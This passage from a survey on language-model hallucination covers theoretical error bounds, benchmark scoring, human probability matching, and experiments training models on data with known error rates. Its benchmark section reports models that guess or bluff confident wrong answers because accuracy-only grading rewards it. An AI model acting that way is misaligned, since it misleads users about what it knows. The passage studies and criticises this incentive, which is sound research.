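again with 99% probability. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point, and with a billion examples the third is about the same. If 20% of the birthday examples are one-offs and δ is zero, the model errs on at least 18.9% of birthday prompts. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound can't be raised much. The prompts have to resemble the training data, and someone who asks only about celebrities will see far fewer errors.

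In an experiment that varies the share of false documents, a perfect imitator's error rate would fall to zero along with that share. But a real model trained on limited data can still err on a fifth of the questions when no documents are false, provided that the questions include facts it never saw.

A model's own limits can also cause errors, even when no facts are missing. A *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether a sentence containing "was completely out of" began with "She" or "He". Even with clean data, it therefore picks the wrong pronoun at least half the time when the two are equally common. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

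### Models that escape the bound

Some models never err, and for them δ cancels the rest of the bound. A model that always says "I don't know" gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in the data, so its δ is close to 1. A model that only recites training documents gives no probability to unseen facts, although 20% of new birthday statements contain them, so its δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, disagreeing with several authors who have called it inevitable in general.

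The database program abstains much more often than people do in writing, so it is badly calibrated about how often statements occur in text. But its answers are all correct, and users lose nothing when a program lacks this kind of calibration.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to stop hallucination, though. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) attribute the unavoidable hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting to *innovation*, the probability that a model puts on statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating.

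Both results assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out reasoning from known facts to new ones. A model that works out a sum it has never seen also innovates, but its answer can be correct. Das and Srivastava also note that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the data, so if the source is Wikipedia, everything in it counts as fact. A myth that the model copies from its data would count as fact too, so copied errors are in addition to those these theorems predict.

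### When the best guess is bad

Always giving the most probable answer removed the errors about the capital of Australia, but it does almost nothing for a birthday the model hasn't seen. With no other information, each of 365 dates has a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%, so a sampled date is right as often as the top one. Even if some clue raised one date to 2%, choosing that date would still be wrong 98% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help either, because the votes are spread across many dates.

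Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Greedy decoding would probably have repeated a single date, which would have looked more reliable but been no more likely to be right.

The remedy is to abstain, and the most probable reply may already be an abstention. Suppose that writers answer questions like this 95% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 5%. A calibrated model with no information about the date gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each date 0.26%, so "I don't know" is about 19 times as probable as any single date. Greedy decoding can still miss it. If replies that give a date start with the month, each month has a probability of about 8% as the first token, compared with 5% for the abstention, so the model picks a month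 and then has to complete the date. Real text may also contain too few abstentions to make "I don't know" the most probable reply, because people who don't know an answer seldom publish a document to say so.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and it has reduced hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even guessing a birthday the model never saw in training gains 1/365 of a point on average.

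"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. These include GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The exception was WildBench, where a grading model scores replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors and a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so a bluff could still score higher than "I don't know".

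*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of this work in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

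Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

### Putting a price on errors

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects

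p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make models answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives and may be easier to explain.

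Penalties for wrong answers also increase the loss from sampling. The table uses a calibrated model that gives two possible answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. Choosing the more probable answer is right 70% of the time, while sampling is right 58% of the time.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, always the favourite | Expected score, sampled answer | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
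| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Give the favourite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Give the favourite |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −0.68 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −3.20 | Abstain |

If a model has never seen a person's birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer makes abstaining better than guessing. But a model that assigns 95% probability to a popular misconception will state it at every threshold in the table, so penalizing wrong answers helps much more with guesses than with confident errors.

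Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into each question, which they call an *open rubric*. Without it, a model has to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. They tested the effect on incentives with a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands, and otherwise the model abstains. These are the results when the question didn't mention the marking scheme, with the error rates worked out from the published scores:

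| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, which suggests that many of the errors were scattered guesses that a second attempt didn't reproduce. Errors that survived were mostly ones that the model made consistently. A developer who looked only at accuracy would nevertheless reject the safeguard, because accuracy fell for all four models. With open rubrics it improved every model's score at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

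Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections and adoption

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted that people don't agree on what a hallucination is. The theorems don't need an agreed definition, because they apply to any set of outputs that someone labels as errors. But a measured hallucination rate still depends on who does the labelling.

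Even better models will sometimes need to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Web search helps with many other questions, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary marking still rewards a guess.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to everyday use. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too crude to cover a reply such as "probably Canberra". The evidence for their causal claim is incomplete. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard that works, but it doesn't measure how much those scores influence what developers train and release.

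Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. The American SAT did so for years, and India's engineering entrance exam does too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than plain accuracy but not right for every use. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous, while one about an acronym does little harm.

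## Probability matching in people

Psychologists found probability matching in the early 1950s with a simple guessing game. On each trial, the participant predicts whether a green or a red light will come on. Green has, say, a 70% chance every time, whatever came before. Participants aren't told this and have to learn it by watching the lights. Many end up predicting green on about 70% of trials.

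Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, explain why probability matching looks irrational. Predicting red gives a 30% chance of a prize when predicting green gives a 70% chance of the same prize. Researchers have observed the behaviour in hundreds of experiments, as Newell, Koehler and colleagues note in *Probability matching in risky choice* (2012). But Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist’s Perspective on Probability Matching*, found conflicting views about what the term means and whether the data are sound. One difficulty is that a group's average can match the probabilities even when no individual's predictions do. If 40% of a group always predict green and the other 60% toss a coin, the group predicts green 70% of the time.

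### The cups task

In the light game, a participant may have misjudged the odds, suspected a hidden sequence or got bored. Koehler and James designed a game with fewer of these problems. A student sat at a table with ten pairs of upside-down cups, one green and one red in each pair. For each pair, the experimenter had rolled a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones, and had put a Canadian dollar coin under the cup of the colour that came up. The student, who knew the odds from the start, dropped a ring over one cup in each pair and kept the coins under the ringed cups. The cups stayed down until the student had made all ten guesses. For half of the students, red was the more common colour. Some students played for paper tokens worth a dollar instead of coins, with equivalent results.

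Of 84 students, 36 (43%) maximised by choosing green every time, and 22 (26%) matched by choosing it exactly seven times. Counting everyone within one guess of either strategy gives 41 maximisers and 38 matchers. Maximising finds 7 coins on average, compared with 5.8 for matching.

Before lifting the cups, the experimenter described two imaginary players, one who had chosen green all ten times and one who had chosen green seven times and red three times. Of the 21 exact matchers who answered, nine (43%) said that the all-green player should expect to earn more, and the same number said they would play that way next time. Koehler and James conclude that many matchers had failed to think of maximising, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

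If so, mentioning it beforehand should help. In a second experiment with 158 students, about half read the two strategies before the game and said which they thought would win more money. Nobody told them the right answer. In this group, 53% then maximised, choosing the more common colour every time, compared with 35% of the others. But some students evidently had other reasons for not maximising. When the students who had read the strategies first were asked again after guessing, 31% of those who said that maximising earns more had not done it.

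The students also took a three-question test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think of 10. In the first cups experiment, 74% of the students who got all three questions right maximised, compared with 11% of those who got none right.

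Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Probability matching and statistical naïveté*, suspected that many people can't tell which strategy does better, even after seeing both. They tested 907 Americans online with a similar game and asked how many of ten coins each strategy would find. In their first experiment, matchers expected 5.9 coins from matching and 6.0 from maximising, while maximisers expected 5.2 and 6.9. But in the third experiment, most of the matchers who ranked the strategies correctly went on to recommend matching again.

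The share of people who match also depends on the form they fill in. When Barlow and colleagues asked for a click on each pair of cups, 43% of participants matched and 45% maximised, counting those within one guess. When they asked for the total number of green and red cups instead, 62% matched and 19% maximised. Some of the first group may have maximised because clicking straight down one side is the quickest way to complete that form.

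People also match probabilities when there are more than two options. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colour of the card in each of five envelopes. The cards came from a deck with four colours, of which green was the most common. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other guessed green five times. About 30% chose two greens and one of each other colour, which is as close to the deck's proportions as five guesses allow. In a later experiment with the same task, described by Koehler and James, 15% of participants maximised when the experimenters presented it as a lottery, while 43% maximised when the experimenters presented it as a test of statistical competence and advised people to reconsider their first guesses.

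### Incentives, feedback and practice

Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, used the older kind of task, in which people learn the odds as they play. In three experiments they offered large financial incentives, regular feedback and long training. Large proportions of participants adopted the optimal strategy, and all three factors contributed to this.

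In two of these experiments, participants saw after every 50 trials how often they had been right and how often an optimal strategy would have been. Shanks and colleagues counted people as maximisers if they predicted the more likely outcome at least 50 times in a row. Koehler and James report that 6 of 16 participants did so in 300 trials, and 8 of 12 eventually did so when given 1,800 trials.

Shanks and colleagues take their results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James find it striking that people needed so many trials despite repeated feedback that a better strategy existed. I think both readings are compatible with samples this small, and that most people can lose the habit of matching, but slowly.

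*Rational After All* compared adults with 20 Guinea baboons on the same task. The baboons tended to maximise, while the humans *over-matched*, choosing the better option more often than its probability but not always. Both tendencies grew stronger with time, so earlier studies may have stopped too soon to show where people settle. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments on the two species and argues that neither humans nor other primates match by default. Results from other animals conflict, with reports of matching in ants, bees, fish and pigeons and of maximising in several species.

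Very young children also tend to maximise, even when they can't say which outcome is more likely. Maximising therefore doesn't require insight. If choosing green is rewarded more often, ordinary reinforcement strengthens that habit. Koehler and James cite an experiment that fits this explanation. Participants knew the exact odds from the start, so feedback added no information about them, yet those who got feedback moved further towards maximising than those who didn't.

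### Expecting seven greens

Koehler and James propose that people match probabilities because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who hears about ten rolls of the die immediately expects seven greens and three reds. That is a good estimate of how many of each will come up, but they also use it to decide what to guess.

If this is right, matching should become less common when people think about each roll separately. James and Koehler published three tests of this in 2011, each with 70/30 odds and ten guesses. In one, some participants played the same game ten times, while others played ten games with the same odds but different equipment, such as a wheel or a bingo cage. Another compared ten rolls of one die with single rolls of ten differently marked dice. In the third, everyone had the same die, but some participants first answered a question about the totals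 they expected over ten rolls, and others about which colour was more likely on a single roll.

| Condition | Matched exactly | Maximised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same game ten times | 38% | 44% |
| Ten different games | 3% | 70% |
| Same die ten times | 18% | 56% |
| Ten different dice | 3% | 76% |
| First asked about ten rolls | 61% | 20% |
| First asked about one roll | 38% | 48% |

The odds and the best strategy were the same in every row, so the differences must come from how people thought about the guesses. The payments were imaginary, but maximising was about as common in the cups task, which used real payments. The experiments do not show whether expectations have the same effect when people learn the odds from experience, as in the light game.

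### Looking for a pattern

People may also match because they don't believe the sequence is random. If the lights followed a fixed pattern, someone who worked it out would predict every light correctly, and so would predict green as often as green appeared. Someone still testing possible patterns might also predict green about that often.

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested this with a task in which one half was random and the other had a real pattern. People who matched in the random half were more likely to find the pattern than people who maximised. But some matchers seemed to be using a shortcut called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a guess that was right and switching after one that was wrong. With two lights, this means always predicting the colour that has just appeared, so the guesses have the same proportions as the lights.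 In one of the two experiments, the people who used this shortcut had low working memory capacity.

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether people still match when they have no chance to find or use a pattern. Participants guessed the colours of marbles drawn from a bag. Some first watched 40 draws one at a time, while others heard only the totals, 30 green and 10 red. Some then guessed 20 more draws in order, while others only stated how many times they wanted to guess each colour. Matching was no less common among people who heard and gave only totals. Across all conditions, 46 people matched exactly and 14 maximised.

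So people can match without looking for patterns, but the experiment doesn't rule out pattern search in other tasks. Asking for totals could also encourage people to match their expectations, which might hide a decline in pattern search. Newer evidence is mixed. An early study found less matching when a second task occupied people's attention, as one would expect if matching required an effortful search, but Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, failed to replicate the result. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, did find an association between matching and pattern search, but an association alone doesn't show which causes the other. Someone who has already decided to guess seven greens and three reds still has to decide where to put the reds, and so might start looking for a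 pattern.

People who maximise can miss a pattern when one exists. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell gave individuals and groups of three a task with 288 random trials and 288 trials that repeated a sequence of twelve. The groups did as well as the best individuals on the random trials, but were no more accurate than the average individual on the repeating ones. Recordings of their discussions showed that the groups that missed the pattern tended to be those that had accepted maximising as good enough and stopped searching.

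### Deciding from one mental sample

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) describe a process much closer to what a language model's decoder does. They propose that people often decide by imagining one or a few possibilities, drawn in proportion to their plausibility, instead of weighing all of them.

Some evidence of probability matching comes from everyday estimates. Researchers told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as much as the plausible times did, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. Differences in what people know about baking could also produce this variation, but they can't explain why other studies found independent errors in repeated guesses by the same person.

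Suppose someone draws k mental samples and picks the option that most of them favour. If the more likely option is correct with probability p, and the majority of samples favours it with probability q, the person's accuracy is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), the same as for a model that gives the more likely answer with probability q. With one sample, q equals p and the person probability matches. When p is 70%, one sample gives an accuracy of 58%, three give about 61%, five about 63% and eleven about 67%. Even unlimited samples give only 70%, so drawing more samples improves accuracy only slightly.

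Those gains can take too much time to be worthwhile. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds who needs one second to act and earns a dollar for each correct choice. Guessing at random earns about $50. If each mental sample also takes a second, drawing one before every choice leaves time for only 50 choices, which earn at most $50. Faster sampling can make it worthwhile to draw samples, but only a few. If a wrong choice costs as much as a right one earns, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

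This explanation fits the cake better than the cups. Someone looking at a die with seven green faces doesn't need to imagine any rolls to see which colour is more likely. If people drew a fresh sample for each guess, they should also match across ten different games, but only 3% of James and Koehler's participants matched exactly in that case. Their guesses should also vary more. If each guess had an independent 70% chance of being green, about 38% of the people who guessed green six, seven or eight times would have guessed it exactly seven times. In the first cups experiment, 22 of 38 such students (58%) did, which suggests that many were deliberately aiming for seven.

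### When matching makes sense

Competition can make matching the best policy, as Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) showed with competitive choice tasks in *Of matchers and maximizers*. Suppose ten birds share two feeding sites, one with 70 seeds an hour and the other with 30. If all ten go to the richer site, each gets 7 seeds, and a bird that moves to the other site gets 30. Always choosing the richer site therefore works well only if enough other birds choose the poorer one. Once seven birds are at the richer site and three at the poorer, each gets 10 and none gains by moving.

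Another good reason to vary one's choices is to learn. In the light game, participants see which light came on regardless of their prediction, so predicting red yields no extra information. A doctor choosing between two new treatments, however, learns only about the one the patient receives. In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving each treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the better one, a method now called *Thompson sampling*. A computer draws one plausible cure rate for each treatment from the current evidence and picks the treatment with the higher rate.

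Suppose treatment A has cured its only patient, treatment B has failed with its only patient, and every cure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The probability that A is better is then 5/6, so the next patient gets A with probability 5/6. As results accumulate, it becomes almost certain which treatment is better, and nearly every patient receives that one.

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the *best* one, which is different from how often it succeeds. After a few hundred trials of the light game, a participant can be almost certain that green is the more common colour. Thompson sampling would then choose green almost every time, so it doesn't justify predicting red on 30% of trials.

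### People and language models

A language model that outputs Canberra in 70% of its replies and Sydney in 30% produces the same proportions as a human matcher, but most explanations of human matching don't apply to it. A student in the cups task can see the rings already on the table and plan the rest. A model that gets the same question in ten separate conversations has no memory of its other replies unless a developer adds one, so it can't aim for seven Canberras in ten or look for a pattern across the replies. The proportions come from the distribution the model learned and from the sampler.

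Separate replies from a model should therefore show the scatter that the cups players lacked. Ten independent draws at 70/30 contain exactly seven Canberras only about 27% of the time. The closest human parallel is someone who answers from a single mental sample. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, a majority vote over k independent replies brings the same gains as extra mental samples. But such a person stops at one sample because of time pressure, which doesn't explain why a model samples. The model has already computed its next-token probabilities before the draw, and picking the largest takes essentially no extra computation.

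The guessing games also leave out popular myths. When a die has seven green faces, the most common outcome is by definition the best guess, so a person who learns to maximise in the cups task always gains on average. A model that always gives the most common answer in its data may not gain, because that answer can be false.

A language model's guesses are more comparable to people's when it makes a series of them in one reply. The model produces each guess from text that includes the earlier ones, so it could keep to a quota or continue an apparent pattern, as people do. Researchers who give prediction tasks to language models therefore need to distinguish a series of guesses in one conversation from single guesses in separate conversations.

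## Models trained on data with a known share of errors

The most direct test of whether models err at base rates is to train them on data with a known share of false statements and count their errors.

### Mislabelled dogs

An early test of this kind used photographs instead of text. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs as cats in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the dogs as cats, while the other classes were unaffected.

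Another experiment used only the labels "animal" and "object", and 30% of the cats were labeled "object". These errors made up only 3% of all the training labels, and the labels did not identify which animals were cats. The network still labeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects and largely got the other animals right, rather than spreading a small error over all the animals.

For each photograph, these classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The same photograph therefore always gets the same answer. This shows that a system can match probabilities without sampling. Its errors are fixed in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so lowering the temperature would not remove any of them.

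Nakkiran and Bansal also varied the share of wrong labels on one class from 0 to 100%. The network's error rate rose roughly in line with that share. An ideal classifier would have ignored the wrong labels while they were in the minority and followed them once they were in the majority.

The classifiers' top answers may have matched the share of errors in the training labels because these classifiers act somewhat like the nearest-neighbour method that Cover and Hart analysed, for which Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of the result. That method gives a new dog the label of the training photograph it most resembles, and 30% of the dogs it might resemble have the wrong label. Log loss doesn't explain the matching, because it rewards matching in a model's probabilities rather than in its top answers. Decision trees and other methods that don't train on a proper scoring rule also behaved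 in the same way.

The effect depends on fitting every label. Early in training, a network had learned few of the wrong labels and made few of the same errors on new photographs. Voting among several separately trained classifiers also came much closer to the ideal, because their mistakes fall on different photographs. One type of network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs made errors on other photographs as well as those of cats. Nakkiran and Bansal can't say exactly which classifiers and datasets follow the pattern.

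When a network fits noisy labels perfectly, later theorists call the overfitting *benign* if the network still does about as well as possible on new examples, *catastrophic* if it does little better than guessing, and *tempered* if it falls in between. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved that for deep networks with on-off weights, overfitting is tempered both in the smallest network that fits all the labels and in a network picked at random from all those that fit them.

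If each label is wrong with an independent probability e and there are enough examples, such a network disagrees with new noisy labels at a rate close to 2e(1 − e), which is also the matcher's error rate on a two-answer question. The network and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the formula implies that the network's own error rate is about e. When 30% of labels are wrong, the network disagrees with about 42% of new noisy labels and about 30% of the true ones.

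The proof assumes that no example appears twice with different labels. Training data for language models regularly contains contradictory answers to the same question, and no single top answer can match them all. But a fact that appears in only one document has no contradictory answer in the data. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 obscure birthdays, each from a single document, and 300 of those documents are wrong. The model then gives the wrong date for 300 people at any temperature, and taking the most common of many replies gives the same 300 errors. The model's error rate across all the birthdays matches the 30% error rate in the data, although the model isn't uncertain about any one of them.

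### Two biographies of one person

When training data contradicts itself on a single question, language models do divide their probability between the competing answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people, differing in one fact, such as the person's university. They mixed these with single biographies of 1,000 other people and continued pretraining four language models on the mixture. They gave each model the start of a sentence about where a person had studied or worked and measured the probability of each of the two competing answers.

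| Model | Probability of one version | Probability of the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 40% |
| OPT-2.7B | 34% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 37% |

The split is nearly even in all four, as matching predicts, although 16% to 31% of the probability went to answers that neither biography gave. Since the people are invented, neither version is true, so the experiment can detect matching but not a preference for truth. Equal frequency also doesn't guarantee an even split. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models favoured claims from formal text with fewer spelling mistakes.

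### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Researchers can use mathematics to test for a preference for truth, because correct solutions all follow from the same rules, while wrong ones can contain many kinds of errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

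Some models trained on random errors. For example, a step that should read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. Other models trained on coherent errors, made by applying one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of the same type.

Krestnikov shows that the usual measure of a model's preference for right solutions exaggerates that preference. The measure compares the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution, and counts how often the right one is more probable. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error belongs to which problem. It gives 50% to the right solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The right solution is then more probable in every comparison, although the model has learned only the frequencies.

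Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

Each problem occurs once with the right solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduces the frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. These are the results on the training problems:

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons that the right solution won | Random errors: share of the right solution | Coherent errors: share of the right solution |
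| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the right solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, 9 points more than if it matched the 50% base rate. If it sampled from these solutions, it would be wrong 41% of the time. The right solution is the more probable one in 87.4% of comparisons, but training favours the truth far less than that figure suggests. A separate set of problems, with a different generator, gave almost the same share of probability, 59.4%.

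Small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't imply a preference for falsehood. On a related set of problems with no errors, the share should have been 100%, but the smallest model reached only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

The right solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. The shares slightly below 50% occurred because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share in the largest model was 49.3%.

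Krestnikov repeated the test with a newer architecture, Qwen3, at sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and on problems that the models hadn't seen. The models preferred the right solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% of the time against coherent ones. The preference didn't grow with size over this range, but these models saw less than half of their training texts, so longer training might change the result. A model with an older architecture, about the same size as the smallest of these, showed almost no preference.

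### When the model can predict the error

A model might give random errors less probability because it cannot tell from the problem which error will follow. To test this, Krestnikov made the errors predictable. Each wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus an offset from a table of ten, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model that learned this pattern could predict the wrong answer as well as the right one.

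At 474 million parameters, the share of the right solution was 54.9% with random errors, 5 points above the matching value, and 43.4% with learnable errors, 7 points below it. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. Random and learnable errors differed in the same way at every size up to 3.08 billion parameters.

At 474 million parameters, the right solution held 65.1% of the probability split between it and the particular wrong solution that the pattern selected. Its overall share fell below 50% because other wrong solutions also received probability. An overall share below 50% therefore doesn't show that the models preferred the false answer, and it could mean that they were only less sure of the right one. The two training sets also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn.

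### More errors than correct solutions

Krestnikov then raised the base rate of error by giving each problem two or four random errors for every correct solution. These results are for 86 million parameters, on a broader selection of problems:

| Wrong solutions for each right one | Base rate of error | Share of the right solution if the model matches | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 56.3% |
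| 2 | 67% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 36.1% |

With four errors for every correct solution, a sampler would choose a wrong solution about 64% of the time, compared with the 80% share of wrong solutions in the data. More errors in the data led to more errors in the output, but the correct solution's advantage over what its frequency would predict did not shrink. Among solutions of equal length, this advantage was almost the same with one error per correct solution as with two, and somewhat larger with four, but Krestnikov avoids concluding that it grew.

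When errors follow a coherent rule, models tend to favour whichever solution is more common in their training data. In the smallest models, the false solution had the higher probability on 53% of problems when right and wrong solutions were equally common, 72% when 60% of solutions were wrong, and 90% when 80% were. Comparing two solutions is fair here because a coherent rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. An ideal imitator would favour the false solution on every problem as soon as it was in the majority. These models didn't go that far, but they showed no sign of favouring the correct solution when it was in the minority.

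Greedy decoding increased the difference between the two kinds of error. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8%, compared with 35.5% for those trained on coherent errors. The difference was largest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%, and neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic. Random errors split the false half of the probability among many solutions, so the right one can be the most probable even if its probability hasn't risen. This also explains why the 12-million-parameter models differed by 15 points under greedy decoding, although they showed no preference for the truth in their share figures.

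A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for coherent errors. Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this isn't very informative, because a model that only reproduced frequencies would favor the true paragraph in nearly every such pair. Summing the probabilities of all possible replacements didn't work either, because a paragraph with a single name had about 2,800 false versions, and even a model trained on unaltered text gave the true one only 5.6% of the total.

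### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper had a more ambitious thesis, that compression explains why models assign more probability to true statements. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress that text, and one set of true rules takes less space than thousands of unrelated errors. If this explanation were right, models should assign less probability to a system of falsehoods the more complicated it is.

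Two experiments seemed designed to confirm this. One replaced the single false rule with several, chosen at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the share of comparisons that the right solution won rose from 47% to 79%, but its share against all the wrong solutions hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The other experiment increased the number of constants stored in a false rule from 1 to 64. The right solution's share against the one wrong solution in the data rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible wrong solutions fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

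Krestnikov withdrew the claims that more complicated falsehoods lose more probability, that the effect appears at every model size, and that coherent errors fall below chance. One result from the second experiment remains unexplained. The simplest rule, which had a single constant, was a coherent error, yet the right solution received 55.6% of the probability when compared with it. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, so some coherent errors may be easier to filter than others.

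### Why sampling can't beat the best expert

The small advantage for truth in Krestnikov's models comes from imperfect imitation. A perfect imitator would have no such advantage, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how well it can do in *Transcendence*. They use *transcendence* to mean that a model outperforms every expert whose work it trained on.

Suppose that k experts supply the training data and that each is equally likely to have produced any given example. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest log loss gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If the model samples at temperature 1, its expected score on a question is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores. This holds for every question, so it also holds for the whole test:

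model's score = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / k

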